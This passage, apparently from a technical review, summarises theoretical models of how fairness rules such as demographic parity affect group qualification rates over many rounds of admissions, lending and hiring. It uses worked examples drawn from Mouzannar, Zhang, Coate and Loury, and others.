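Mouzannar and colleagues think it more realistic that the unconstrained policy leaves the groups unequal. This can happen when there are multiple equilibria, meaning several qualification rates that would each reproduce themselves. A group with many accepted members might offer its young people role models, contacts and good reasons to study, while a group with few would not. Let a be the group's acceptance rate, and suppose that

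f₁ = 0.92 − 0.5(1 − a)² and f₀ = 0.08 + 0.5a²

At an acceptance rate of 20%, a qualified person has a 60% chance of staying qualified, and an unqualified person has a 10% chance of becoming qualified. At an acceptance rate of 80%, these chances are 90% and 40%. With no fairness rule, the acceptance rate equals the qualification rate. A group whose qualification rate starts below 50% then drifts down to 20%, while one that starts above 50% rises to 80%. A group at exactly 50% would stay there, but any small disturbance would send it toward 20% or 80%.

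A square diagram shows both groups at once, with A's qualification rate along the bottom and B's up the side. The groups are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. Lines at 50% for each group divide the square into quarters. Each quarter contains one equilibrium, and arrows lead to it from everywhere in that quarter. The equilibria at (20%, 20%) and (80%, 80%) lie on the diagonal. At the other two, one group is at 80% and the other at 20%. If A starts at 60% and B at 30%, the population is in the bottom right quarter and moves towards (80%, 20%). Mouzannar and colleagues draw a similar diagram with three stable levels per group, which gives nine joint equilibria, six of them unequal.

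Parity changes the arrows. Under-acceptance lowers A, so the population moves left to the diagonal and then down it to (20%, 20%). Over-acceptance, if it works, raises B, so the population moves up to the diagonal and then up along it to (80%, 80%). The table shows these paths, still with groups of equal size and a gain of 1. The loss from an unqualified person is 2 for under-acceptance and 0.5 for over-acceptance.

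| Policy | A and B after three rounds | A and B in the long run | Long-run gain per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 62.5%, 27.1% | 80%, 20% | 50 |
| Under-acceptance | 32.0%, 27.1% | 20%, 20% | 20 |
| Over-acceptance, people respond to the whole acceptance rate | 62.5%, 56.7% | 80%, 80% | 80 |
| Over-acceptance, people respond only to acceptances of the qualified | 62.5%, 27.1% | 80%, 20% | 35 |

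Under-acceptance harms A quickly. A's acceptance rate falls from 60% to 30% in the first round, leaving its members with the same poor prospects as B's. A qualified member's chance of staying qualified drops from 84% to 67.5%, and within three rounds A has lost almost half of its qualified members.

In the last row, B's members ignore acceptances of unqualified people, so a = a₁ in the formulas. Over-acceptance then has no effect on B's qualifications, and the institution must accept three-quarters of B's unqualified members in every round to maintain parity.

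The third and fourth theorems generalise these results, assuming that staying qualified is always at least as easy as becoming qualified and that B does not start exactly on a tipping point. Under-acceptance then always brings both groups to the qualification level B would have reached by itself. In the long run it can never earn the institution more than the unconstrained policy, and it can permanently lower A's qualifications. Over-acceptance is not guaranteed to equalise the groups. If it does, both reach the level A would have reached by itself, so B ends at least as well qualified as under the unconstrained policy, and the institution earns at least as much.

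At best, over-acceptance raises B to the level A is approaching. If A had started at 40% in the example, below the tipping point, both groups would have ended at 20% under any of these policies.

The theorems also don't predict whether over-acceptance will succeed in a real case, because that depends on f₁ and f₀, which nobody has measured for this purpose. Mouzannar and colleagues relate this to the dispute over "mismatch", the claim that admitting less-prepared students to demanding universities leaves fewer of them qualified. In their model either side can be right, depending on how the population responds, so settling the dispute requires evidence.

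### A partial penalty can widen the gap

Over many rounds, partial enforcement can be worse than either full parity or no rule, even though in a single round of lending a moderate penalty on unequal acceptance rates avoided the harm that full parity caused. Montaseri and Gohari (2024), in *Impact of Fairness Regulations on Institutions' Policies and Population Qualifications*, give an example with three levels of qualification, worth +2, −1 and −2 to the institution. Groups A and B are equal in size, and at the start 60% of A and 40% of B are worth accepting. The institution is penalized by λ times the difference in acceptance rates.

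Below λ = 0.5, the penalty is too small to change any decision, and the gap gradually closes by itself. Above λ = 1, the institution equalises the acceptance rates and they stay equal. Between these values, the institution accepts B's near misses, who are worth −1, but not B's members worth −2, and the gap grows beyond its original 20 points. It grows because of a lack-of-motivation effect, in which acceptance makes a person less likely to be qualified later. In the example, an accepted near miss is less likely to rise to +2 and more likely to fall to −2 than a rejected one. The penalty leads the institution to accept near misses in B but not in A, so only B suffers the effect.

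The example depends on acceptance being harmful. If acceptance never lowers a person's chance of moving up or raises their chance of moving down, and people move only one level at a time, Montaseri and Gohari prove that the groups are equal in the only possible equilibrium, whatever the size of the penalty. They did not prove that the population always reaches this equilibrium, but it did in all 100 of their simulations under these conditions. In another set of simulations, they started from the grades of real law students and drew the responses at random, without requiring that acceptance help. With a weak penalty, the gap ended larger than it began in 7 of 20 cases. Since the responses were random, this is little evidence of how often a real penalty would widen the gap.

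This model has no tipping points when the penalty is zero and people can move from any level to any other, because each person responds only to their own acceptance or rejection. In the role-model example, people also respond to how many others in their group get in, which allows one group to stay at 80% while the other stays at 20%.

### Why parity always closes the gap in some models

Paaßen, Bunge and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic fairness*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about parity. In their model an institution has a fixed number of places and gives them to the people with the highest scores. Between rounds, each group's mean score μ loses a fraction α of its value and gains an amount proportional to the group's acceptance rate P:

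next μ = (1 − α)·μ + β·P

In the paper's example, group A has 200 members, group B has 100, and there are 50 places. Scores follow an exponential distribution, in which most people score low and a few score very high. The value of α is 0.5 and that of β is 5.

A small lead is now self-reinforcing. Suppose A's mean is 2 and B's is 1.5. The top 50 scorers then include 19.4% of A and 11.2% of B. The gap between the means grows from 0.5 to 0.66 after one round and to 0.89 after two. Eventually A's mean settles at 2.5, B's falls to zero, and A takes every place. This happens even though the institution accepts exactly the people who would succeed, whom the model defines as those with the top 50 scores. The institution therefore satisfies equal opportunity throughout.

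Under parity, each group has an acceptance rate of one in six. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the acceptance term, leaving

next gap = (1 − α) × gap

The gap halves every round whatever the starting scores, and both means settle at 5/3. The highest scorers in each group are then also the highest scorers overall, so the rule no longer constrains the institution. The population's average score is the same in both equilibria, because a fixed number of places confers a fixed total benefit. Parity therefore divides the benefit evenly without increasing it, and A ends with a lower mean than it would have without parity.

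The vicious cycle requires places to be scarce. For exponentially distributed scores, Paaßen and colleagues calculate that, without demographic parity, equality is unstable when there are places for less than about 37% of the population. With more places, one group's small lead can fade by itself.

This model differs from that of Mouzannar and colleagues in assuming that a group benefits from its acceptance rate alone, no matter which of its members get in. Parity therefore benefits both groups equally, because it gives them the same acceptance rate. In the role-model example, over-acceptance worked for the same reason when people responded to the whole acceptance rate, and it failed when they distinguished between qualified and unqualified acceptances. Paaßen and colleagues describe their model as "not necessarily realistic", and intend it to show that a perfectly accurate institution can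 maintain inequality in some settings. The model does show this, but it offers little support for parity where accepting an unprepared person may do harm, because its assumption rules out that possibility.

*Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (Williams and Kolter, 2019) models lending with a milder assumption of the same kind. A group's average chance of repayment next year depends on who gets loans this year, again by the same formula for both groups. A myopic lender with no fairness rule applies one fixed threshold to everybody, so the groups converge. A lender that plans ahead separately for each group can leave the groups unequal, because it will lend at a loss to a group that it expects to become profitable but give up on one that is too far behind. In one example, groups that start with an average repayment chance of at least 76% rise to 97.6%, while those that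 start lower settle at 61.7%.

Parity prevents the split, since the lender can no longer set a stricter threshold for the group that is behind. When Williams and Kolter applied the model to the 2003 credit scores, parity lowered the white group's average at first, but both groups eventually rose above where the white group had started. However, the model treats loans as far more beneficial than Liu and colleagues did. In the example above, a loan raises the group's future average if the borrower has more than about a 20% chance of repaying, compared with 67% in Liu and colleagues' simulation. The convergence result covers only lenders that stay above the 20% point, so it excludes the over-lending that made parity harmful in their work.

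Convergence also requires the lender to rank applicants equally accurately in both groups. Williams and Kolter find that otherwise the averages never meet, except in special cases. For example, if the lender is worse at finding B's good borrowers, equal acceptance rates do not help B catch up fully.

### Gaps that chance reopens

All of these models ignore luck. They assume that if each person has a 90% chance of success, exactly 90% of people succeed, so two groups that become equal stay equal. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, drop this assumption and start with two identical groups.

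In the model, people are high or low types, and a college has places for a limited share of the population. It admits high types first and, within each type, accepts the same proportion of both groups. A person who attends has a high chance, say 90%, of being a high type in the next generation. A high type who doesn't attend has a smaller chance, and a low type who doesn't attend has none. The groups end up equal on average. With that 90% chance and places for 30% of the population, 27% of each group are high types in the long run.

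Around that average, gaps keep opening and closing. One group has a lucky generation, so it sends more people to college and keeps its lead for a while. The size of these gaps depends on the number of people and college places. When only 10% of the population can attend and each group has about 10 members, the largest gap in 100 generations is typically so wide that nearly all the high types belong to one group. With 100 members in each group, the largest gap is still about 10 percentage points. Chance hardly matters in very large populations, so Pokharel and colleagues see this result as more relevant to promotions within a firm or to prestigious fellowships than to university admissions as a whole. Gaps also last longer when college is more effective, because the group that is ahead passes on its lead more reliably.

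A small network advantage makes the gaps permanent. Suppose members of whichever group is ahead have some chance of becoming high types even if they miss out on college, perhaps because they know more successful people. Suppose also that college has places for 30% of the population, 90% of those who attend become high types, and nobody in the trailing group does so without attending. If the leading group's chance without college is only 3%, about 35% of that group end up as high types, compared with 20% of the other. If it is 15%, the trailing group ends up with no high types and no places. Which group trails depends only on which one happened to get ahead first.

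Pokharel and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulations with a continuous range of ability and 500 people in each group. With no network advantage, the groups shared the places about equally. With a small advantage, the leading group took about 60% of the places, and with a larger one it often took more than 70%. Adding more places reduced the imbalance but did not remove it.

The college in this model treats people of the same type alike rather than following demographic parity, so its acceptance rates are equal only while the groups have the same share of high types. If the college instead follows parity by accepting 30% of each group regardless of type, the same equations give about 29% high types in the leading group and 27% in the other. The 3-point network advantage then produces a gap of 2 points instead of 15. But if the college dropped the parity rule once the groups were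 nearly equal, the remaining lead would grow back to 15 points.

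## Theory: many rounds when the groups respond differently

In the many-round models described so far, both groups have the same chances of gaining or losing qualifications after a given decision. In practice, a wealthy student may respond to a rejection by paying for tutoring and retaking the test, while a poor student with the same score cannot. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 model allows for such differences. In it, demographic parity can close, widen or reverse a gap in qualification rates, depending on how people respond to acceptance and how scores relate to qualifications in each group.

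### Hidden qualifications

The institution in Mouzannar and colleagues' model knows exactly who is qualified. Here it has only scores to go on. Let q be a group's qualification rate, and let G₁(x) and G₀(x) measure how common score x is among its qualified and unqualified members. By Bayes' rule, a member with score x is qualified with probability

γ(x) = q·G₁(x) / [q·G₁(x) + (1 − q)·G₀(x)]

Suppose a score is twice as common among qualified people as among unqualified people. Someone with that score has a 67% chance of being qualified if half of their group is qualified, but only a 33% chance if a fifth of their group is. An unconstrained institution therefore requires a higher score from the group with the lower qualification rate, even if qualified people have the same distribution of scores in both groups, and so do unqualified people.

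Under parity, the score thresholds θ_A and θ_B must give equal acceptance rates and meet the condition described in the first section, which in symbols is

p_A·γ_A(θ_A) + p_B·γ_B(θ_B) = u₋/(u₊ + u₋)

where p_A and p_B are the groups' shares of the population, and the right-hand side is the break-even chance. This links the groups' fortunes. With no rule, A's threshold depends only on A's own qualification rate. Under parity, a change in either group's rate moves both thresholds.

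### Leg-up and lack of motivation

After each decision, four probabilities determine whether a person will be qualified in the next round. Each group has its own set.

| | After rejection | After acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified now | T₁₀ | T₁₁ |
| Unqualified now | T₀₀ | T₀₁ |

If the institution accepts a fraction r₁ of the group's qualified members and r₀ of its unqualified members, their average chances of being qualified next time are

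g₁ = r₁·T₁₁ + (1 − r₁)·T₁₀

g₀ = r₀·T₀₁ + (1 − r₀)·T₀₀

and the group's qualification rate then changes as in the earlier model:

next q = q·g₁ + (1 − q)·g₀

Setting next q equal to q gives the equilibrium, g₀/(1 − g₁ + g₀).

Zhang and colleagues use the term "leg-up effect" for cases where acceptance helps people become or stay qualified. The opposite is the lack-of-motivation effect, which made a partial penalty backfire in Montaseri and Gohari's example. Both may operate at once. The leg-up effect dominates if acceptance raises the chance of being qualified next time for both qualified and unqualified people, and the lack-of-motivation effect dominates if acceptance lowers that chance for both.

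Suppose the institution accepts 50% of a single group's qualified members and 10% of its unqualified members, then becomes more generous and accepts 80% and 30%.

| Effect of acceptance | Chance for the qualified | Chance for the unqualified | Equilibrium before | Equilibrium after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of motivation | Falls from 0.8 to 0.7 | Falls from 0.2 to 0.1 | 43% | 38% |
| Leg-up | Rises from 0.7 to 0.8 | Rises from 0.1 to 0.2 | 31% | 37% |

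In the first row, g₁ falls from 0.75 to 0.72 and g₀ from 0.19 to 0.17, so the equilibrium falls from 0.19/0.44 ≈ 0.43 to 0.17/0.45 ≈ 0.38. In the second row, the same generosity raises the group's long-run qualification rate.

In both rows, acceptance changes the two chances by the same amount, so the group's future depends on how many people the institution accepts, not on which ones. If a is the acceptance rate, the equilibrium is 50% − a/4 in the first row and 25% + a/4 in the second. Each ten-point rise in the acceptance rate lowers the equilibrium by 2.5 points in the first row and raises it by 2.5 points in the second.

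The equilibrium formula treats r₁ and r₀ as fixed, but in the full model they change as the institution adjusts its thresholds. Zhang and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists if the thresholds change smoothly with the qualification rates and none of the four probabilities is 0 or 1. There is only one equilibrium if decisions affect later qualifications weakly enough. Their results on parity assume a single equilibrium, so they don't apply to populations with tipping points, like the one in the role-model example.

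### How parity can break an existing equality

Two groups may reach the same qualification rate without a fairness rule. Zhang and colleagues show in their third theorem that imposing either demographic parity or equal opportunity preserves this equality if scores have the same distribution in both groups, among the qualified and among the unqualified, but destroys it if the distributions differ.

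Suppose that acceptance makes members of both groups more likely to be qualified later. A's long-run qualification rate is 25% + a/4, as above. B's is 30% + a/4, because its members are slightly more likely to be qualified after each decision. However, B's scores are less informative, so fewer of its members look like safe choices, and the institution accepts 20% of B compared with 40% of A. Both groups settle at 35%, because B's lower acceptance rate offsets its members' greater likelihood of being qualified. If parity then brings both acceptance rates to 30%, that offset disappears, and A falls to 32.5% while B rises to 37.5%.

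When the score distributions are the same, equally qualified groups already have equal acceptance rates, so parity changes nothing. Parity would also change nothing if the distributions differed but the acceptance rates happened to match, though the theorem does not account for this coincidence. Zhang and colleagues consider equality to be rare without a rule, since it requires particular values of the probabilities.

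### When people respond differently but scores work the same way

The fourth theorem covers groups that start out unequal because their members respond differently to decisions, but in which equally qualified people have the same distribution of scores. The example of the wealthy and the poor student fits if test scores reflect preparation equally well in both groups. In this setting, parity narrows the gap if the leg-up effect dominates and widens it if lack of motivation does. The group that was behind stays behind in both cases.

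For example, suppose B has the probabilities in the single-group table, and each of A's four probabilities is 0.1 higher. The groups are equal in size, and the institution gains as much from a success as it loses from a failure. Scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people.

| Effect of acceptance | A and B, no rule | Gap | A and B, parity | Gap |
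|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 67.6%, 32.4% | 35 points | 62.5%, 37.5% | 25 points |
| Lack of motivation | 59.7%, 40.3% | 19 points | 62.5%, 37.5% | 25 points |

With no rule, the institution accepts 70% of A and 30% of B in the first row, and 61% of A and 39% of B in the second. Under the leg-up effect, A's higher acceptance rate adds to its lead. Under lack of motivation, it holds A back, while B's lower rate keeps more of B's members trying. Parity brings both acceptance rates to 50%, which removes A's extra advantage in the first row and its handicap in the second. The remaining 25-point gap comes from the groups' different responses.

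Parity cannot remove the remaining gap in this example, because the groups' long-run rates could be equal only if the institution accepted everyone from one group and nobody from the other. Whatever it does, A's rate is at least 50% and B's is at most 50%. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the groups' probabilities differ by more than they do here, no thresholds make the long-run rates equal. Zhang (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, reaches a related conclusion about a mortgage lender that must use one threshold for everybody. Under certain conditions, any threshold either preserves the gap or harms the better-off group without helping the other.

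Zhang and colleagues checked the theorem by drawing nine random sets of probabilities for each effect. Parity widened the gap in all nine lack-of-motivation cases, by 0.6 to 9.5 percentage points. It narrowed the gap in all nine leg-up cases, but often only slightly. One gap fell from 61 points to 36, while another fell from 18.2 to 17.7. The median reduction was about 9% of the original gap. Equal opportunity moved the gap in the same direction as parity each time, but by a smaller amount.

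### When parity reverses which group is behind

In the fifth theorem, people in both groups respond to decisions the same way and the leg-up effect dominates. Qualified people's scores have the same distribution in both groups, but unqualified members of B tend to score lower than unqualified members of A. The theorem requires that the institution gain enough from a success, relative to its loss from a failure, to accept people with fairly low scores.

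B falls behind under the unconstrained policy in these conditions. A low score in B is more likely to belong to someone unqualified, so the institution sets a higher threshold for B and rejects more of B's qualified members. Equal opportunity always narrows the resulting gap and never puts B ahead. Parity may narrow the gap or reverse the groups' positions.

The update equation shows when each happens. If the groups have become equally qualified and parity gives them the same acceptance rate, B's threshold must be lower than A's, because more of B's members have low scores. The institution therefore accepts more qualified people and fewer unqualified people from B than from A. If acceptance helps the qualified more than the unqualified, B pulls ahead. If it helps the unqualified more, B stays behind. If it helps both by the same amount, the groups end up equal, because only the acceptance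 rate matters.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, parity put B ahead of A in five of nine random cases, but never by more than 0.06 points. Across the nine cases, the unconstrained policy produced gaps of 0.2 to 26.4 points. Parity reduced every gap to less than 0.2 points, while equal opportunity left gaps of up to 17.4 points. The theorem sets no limit on the size of a reversal, but these cases suggest that near-equality is the more important result when both groups respond alike.

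The lack-of-motivation effect alone does not make parity widen a gap. If acceptance lowers both chances by the same amount, and the four probabilities are the same in A and B, parity still equalises the groups. The gap widens in the fourth theorem because the groups respond differently.

### The simulation on credit scores

Zhang and colleagues applied the model to the 2003 American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had prepared. They estimated how scores were distributed among people who would and would not repay, separately for black and white borrowers. At the start, 34% of the black group and 76% of the white group would repay, and the groups made up 12% and 88% of the population. They then simulated how these repayment rates changed from round to round, always assuming the leg-up effect.

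In one set of runs, black and white borrowers had the same four probabilities of being able to repay next time, depending on whether they could repay now and whether they got a loan. The probability was 90% for people who could repay and got a loan, and 10% for people who could not repay and were refused. The other two probabilities each took five values from 10% to 90%, giving 25 combinations. Without a fairness rule, the black group always ended up with the lower repayment rate. Parity generally brought the two groups' rates together, whatever the combination. Equal opportunity produced equality when people who could repay but were refused a loan had a good chance of being able to repay next time, but it could increase inequality when that chance was low.

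The groups end up nearly equal under parity largely because both are assigned the same probabilities. In five of the 25 combinations, a loan changes the chances of repayers and non-repayers by the same amount, so parity must equalise the groups whatever their scores. In one of these five, loans have no effect, so the groups would converge under any policy.

In other runs, black borrowers had lower chances than white borrowers. For instance, someone unable to repay who was refused a loan had a 10% chance of becoming creditworthy if black and 40% if white. The gap between the groups was larger in these runs. Parity still generally left a smaller gap than equal opportunity did, but it no longer produced equality.

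### Rates that never settle

A population can have an equilibrium and never reach it. In an extreme case, scores carry no information about who is qualified, so the institution accepts everyone in a group when more than half are qualified and nobody otherwise. Suppose 90% of people are qualified after a rejection and 10% after an acceptance. When the qualification rate is 90%, the institution accepts everyone and the rate falls to 10%. It then rejects everyone, and the rate returns to 90%.

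Zhang and colleagues found oscillation in a simulation based on records of 5,278 American defendants scored by COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. Here, the "qualification rate" is the share who would reoffend, and "acceptance" means jail. The simulated court jailed people with a high predicted risk, and the reoffending rate changed in response. When jail lowered everyone's chance of reoffending (the lack-of-motivation effect), the rate oscillated under 29% of the sets of probabilities, but it never oscillated under the leg-up effect. Most populations settled when jail cut the chance of reoffending by no more than half.

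These runs used an unconstrained policy for the whole population, without separating the groups, so they cannot show whether parity causes or prevents oscillation. But they show a limit of the theorems on parity, which compare equilibria and would not describe a population that keeps overshooting its equilibrium.

### Why parity looks better here than in one round of lending

Valdrighi and colleagues cite both this model and Liu and colleagues' one-round model for the finding that a fairness rule imposed in each round may fail over the whole period or harm the disadvantaged group. On credit data, however, Liu and colleagues found that parity could lower the black group's average score, while Zhang and colleagues found that it usually equalised repayment rates.

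The difference comes from the assumed effect of lending to someone who cannot repay, not from the number of rounds. Under the leg-up effect, accepting more of B raises its qualification rate in the very next round.

| | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Loan to someone who cannot repay | Lowers their score by 150 points | Never lowers their chance of repaying next time, and may raise it from 10% to 90% |
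| Refusal | Leaves the score unchanged | Never leaves a person better placed than a loan would |
| Black share of the population | 18% | 12% |
| Main outcome | Change in the group's average score | Gap in long-run repayment rates |

Under Zhang and colleagues' assumptions, over-lending cannot harm B. Parity can give B many loans that its members cannot repay, but each loan still improves B's prospects or leaves them unchanged. Only the lender loses money, however small B is. *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (Rateike, Valera and Forré, 2023) gives an extreme example. In its simulation on the same credit data, a default left the borrower's score unchanged, and a policy that enforced equal opportunity anew in each round ended up lending to everyone.

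In the credit model of Liu and colleagues, a loan helps people who repay and hurts people who default, so the model fits neither the leg-up effect nor lack of motivation. Zhang and colleagues mention this mixed case but prove no theorem about parity for it, because small changes in the probabilities or the score distributions can reverse the conclusion.

The single-group example shows why. Suppose acceptance raises a qualified person's chance of being qualified in the next round from 0.7 to 0.8, and lowers an unqualified person's from 0.2 to 0.1. If the lender accepts 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified members, the equilibrium qualification rate is 43.2%. If it accepts 80% and 30%, the rate is 43.6%, but if it accepts 80% and 50%, the rate is 40.5%. Over-lending can therefore do harm here too, depending on how many of the additional borrowers can repay.

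The two papers also measure success differently. A gap can close partly because A does worse, as in the leg-up example, where parity left A five points lower. Liu and colleagues ask whether B's average score rises, so a fall in A's score would not count as an improvement for B.

Neither paper measured how borrowers respond to decisions. The credit data cover a single point in time, so Zhang and colleagues had to assume values for all four probabilities in each group. To support the leg-up assumption, they cite research by Paxton, Graham and Thraen on group lending in Burkina Faso as evidence that training and leadership among borrowers can improve repayment. This supports training borrowers, but it does not show that a loan alone makes someone who cannot repay more creditworthy.

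Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities can be extremely hard to measure and that small changes in them can alter the conclusions. Estimating them would require records that follow the same people through successive decisions. Rateike and colleagues note that few such datasets exist for fairness research, and that relying on experts' assumptions instead may lead to confirmation bias.

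## Theory: how equal acceptance rates change the incentive to become qualified

The models so far use fixed formulas for how people respond to a decision. Economists usually model people as choosing whether to study or train by comparing the money and effort it takes with the reward. Demographic parity then affects qualifications by changing the reward people expect from becoming qualified. If they are likely to get the job whether or not they are qualified, they have little reason to become qualified.

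Coate and Loury (1993) use this approach in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* to ask whether gains from affirmative action can outlast the policy. They model affirmative action as demographic parity in access to the better jobs. In their model, parity can permanently remove a negative stereotype about B, but it can also preserve or worsen the stereotype, even if the two groups start out identical.

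### When investing pays

Each person decides whether to become qualified before meeting an employer. The employer sees a test score but not the qualification itself. As before, r₁ is the chance that the employer accepts a qualified member of the group, and r₀ is the chance for an unqualified member. If the job is worth w to the worker and becoming qualified costs c, the worker invests when

c ≤ w·(r₁ − r₀)

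Costs differ between people, so the group's qualification rate is the share of members whose cost is below w·(r₁ − r₀). The table shows how this rate depends on the employer's threshold, assuming that costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the job is worth 100. It also assumes that scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 2 for qualified people and 0 for unqualified people.

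| Score threshold | Chance of acceptance if qualified | Chance of acceptance if unqualified | Share who invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 99.9% | 84.1% | 16% |
| 0 | 97.7% | 50.0% | 48% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 15.9% | 68% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 48% |
| 3 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 16% |

People invest most when the threshold is moderate. If it is very high, even qualified people rarely get in, and if it is very low, almost everybody does, so becoming qualified barely changes a person's chances in either case. The effect of lowering B's threshold therefore depends on where the threshold starts. A cut from 3 to 2 triples the share of B who invest, while a cut from 0 to −1 reduces that share by two-thirds.

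### How a low opinion of a group confirms itself

Coate and Loury illustrate the stereotype with a test that has three results: pass, unclear and fail. Suppose half of qualified people pass and the other half get an unclear result, while 20% of unqualified people get an unclear result and the rest fail. The employer gains 1 from accepting a qualified person and loses 4 from accepting an unqualified one, so it breaks even on someone with an 80% chance of being qualified. Costs and the value of the job match the table and are the same in both groups.

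The employer always accepts people who pass and, with no fairness rule, always rejects people who fail. Its decision on an unclear result depends on what share of the group it believes is qualified. If it believes that 80% of A are qualified, a member of A with an unclear result has a 91% chance of being qualified, so the employer accepts them. If it believes that 50% of B are qualified, a member of B with the same result has only a 71% chance, so the employer rejects them.

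Both beliefs turn out to be correct. A qualified member of A is certain to get the job and an unqualified member has a 20% chance, so investing is worth 80 and 80% of A invest. A qualified member of B has a 50% chance and an unqualified member has none, so investing is worth 50 and 50% of B invest. The groups differ only because employers expect them to. If employers believed that 80% of B were qualified, 80% of B would become qualified.

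Employers also earn less because of the stereotype, making 64 units per 100 members of A but only 25 per 100 members of B. No employer can fix this alone, because people invest before they know which employer they will meet. A regulator could give both groups the same incentive by requiring employers to treat applicants with equal scores the same way. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because the regulator would have to see everything the employer sees about each applicant. Acceptance rates are much easier to check, which is a practical argument for parity.

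### The patronizing equilibrium

Before parity, the employer accepts 84% of A and 25% of B. If A makes up 90% of the population, the employer loses least by equalising the rates at 84%, which leaves A's rate unchanged and raises B's.

The employer believes that half of B are qualified. At that rate, accepting everyone who passes or has an unclear result brings B's acceptance rate to only 60%. To reach 84%, the employer must also accept 60% of those who fail. An unqualified member of B now has a 68% chance of getting the job. A qualified member is certain to get it, so investing is worth only 32, and the share of B who invest falls from 50% to 32%. The employer notices the decline and accepts even more of those who fail, which weakens the incentive again. B's qualification rate settles at 20%, with the employer accepting 75% of those who fail.

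Coate and Loury call this a patronizing equilibrium. The employer correctly believes that B is less qualified and therefore sets a lower standard for B, which keeps B less qualified. There is also an equal outcome, in which 80% of each group invests, but it is unstable in this example because any slight doubt about B leads the employer to lower the standard again.

If B instead makes up 20% of the population, the employer would lose more in total by accepting people from B who fail than by refusing some people from A with unclear results. The employer therefore accepts 60% of each group, including everyone from B with an unclear result and nobody who fails. Investing is now worth 80 to members of B, and 80% of them invest. The table follows both cases, assuming employers expect each round's qualification rates to match those of the previous round.

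| | A and B when B is 10% of the population | A and B when B is 20% of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Before parity | 80%, 50% | 80%, 50% |
| After one round | 80%, 32% | 64%, 80% |
| After two rounds | 80%, 24% | 80%, 71% |
| After three rounds | 80%, 21% | 75%, 80% |
| Long run | 80%, 20% | 80%, 80% |
| Long-run acceptance rates | 84%, 84% | 84%, 84% |

The switch comes when B's share is 12%. Size matters for the same reason as in Liu and colleagues' lending model.

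An auditor who checked only acceptance rates could not tell the two long-run outcomes apart, but they would differ if the rule ended. Without the rule, employers accept unclear results from B only if they believe that more than about 62% of B are qualified. In the patronizing case they do not believe this, so B's acceptance rate drops back to 25% once the group has adjusted. In the other case, the rule could end after a single round, because both groups are already above that level.

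The patronizing equilibrium makes B less qualified but its members better off in this example. The value of the jobs they get, minus the cost of investing, averages 12.5 before parity and 82 in the patronizing equilibrium. It would average 52 in the equal outcome, where most of them invest to become qualified. The employer loses 236 units per 100 members of B in the patronizing equilibrium, instead of gaining 25 as it did before parity. The result depends on Coate and Loury's assumption that pay stays the same however many unqualified people hold the job.

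The patronizing outcome also requires people to respond precisely to small incentives. In a laboratory test of the Coate and Loury model, participants invested more than the model predicts in this case (Carlin, Kidd and Pot, 2007, *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*).

### When parity is sure to remove the stereotype

Coate and Loury give a condition under which parity always leads both groups to invest at the same rate. The condition is that raising a group's threshold always lowers its acceptance rate, even after members adjust how much they invest. Equal acceptance rates then require equal thresholds, so members of both groups face the same incentive to invest.

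The condition can fail when the threshold starts low. Raising the threshold excludes some people, but it also encourages people to invest, and more of them then score well. If this response is strong enough, the acceptance rate rises. Two different thresholds can then produce the same acceptance rate, with B at the lower one and poorly qualified.

Either of two circumstances makes the condition likely to hold:

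- **The test reveals little.** If the costs of investing are spread evenly from zero upwards, parity works whenever the lowest score is less than twice as common among unqualified people as among qualified people. If costs follow an exponential distribution, in which most people have low costs and a few have very high ones, the limit is about 8.4 times.
- **Investing is a poor bargain for the average person.** For both kinds of cost distribution, parity works if even the most encouraging threshold makes investing worth less than its average cost.

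The three-result test meets neither requirement, because qualified people never fail it and investing can be worth 80 when the average cost is 50. But parity still removed the stereotype when B was 20% of the population, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Coate and Loury also prove that patronizing equilibria do not depend on this unusual test. Such equilibria exist for a range of job values and employer payoffs if the condition fails at some threshold and A is a large enough majority.

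Removing the stereotype could still leave both groups worse off if employers came to think as badly of A as they had of B. Under-acceptance similarly lowered A to B's level in Mouzannar and colleagues' model.

A related problem arises without any stereotype. Suppose members of B find it harder to become qualified because their schools are worse, and both groups' thresholds are already so low that lowering them further would discourage people from becoming qualified. A modest programme that narrows the gap in acceptance rates lowers B's threshold and raises A's. Fewer members of B then become qualified, more members of A do, and the gap in qualifications grows. If both thresholds had started high, the same programme would have narrowed the gap in qualifications.

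Coate and Loury therefore generally prefer to reward workers directly. In the three-result example, the government could pay members of B a bonus of 25 for getting the job. Investing would then be worth 62.5 to them, and 62.5% would invest, just enough for employers to start accepting workers with unclear results. The government could then phase out the bonus, and B would settle at 80%. A subsidy paid to employers is riskier, because if it exceeded the loss of 4 on an unqualified worker, employers would accept everybody from B, and nobody in B would invest.

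An important exception is when employers have such a low opinion of B that they accept none of its members. A bonus for getting the job is then worthless, because nobody in B expects to be hired. Coate and Loury conclude that affirmative action seems to be the only way to make progress in this case.

### When wages respond

In Coate and Loury's model, the two groups barely interact until the government imposes parity. If B moved to the better equilibrium by itself, A would lose nothing, so A would have no clear reason to resist. Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, argue that this is unrealistic because governments have often barred groups from well-paid work. They add wage competition between firms and a production process that requires both complex jobs, which only qualified people can do, and simple jobs, which anyone can do.

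Qualified workers are now more valuable when they are scarce. If few members of B invest, qualified members of A earn more, so more of A invest, which lowers the reward for investing in B. The groups can specialise even if the economy would have only one equilibrium without any visible difference between them. In one of Moro and Norman's examples, the groups are equal in size and have identical costs.

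| | Group B, unequal outcome | Group A, unequal outcome | Both groups, equal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who invest | 10% | 55% | 27% |
| Average wage minus cost of investing | 0.309 | 0.416 | 0.320 |

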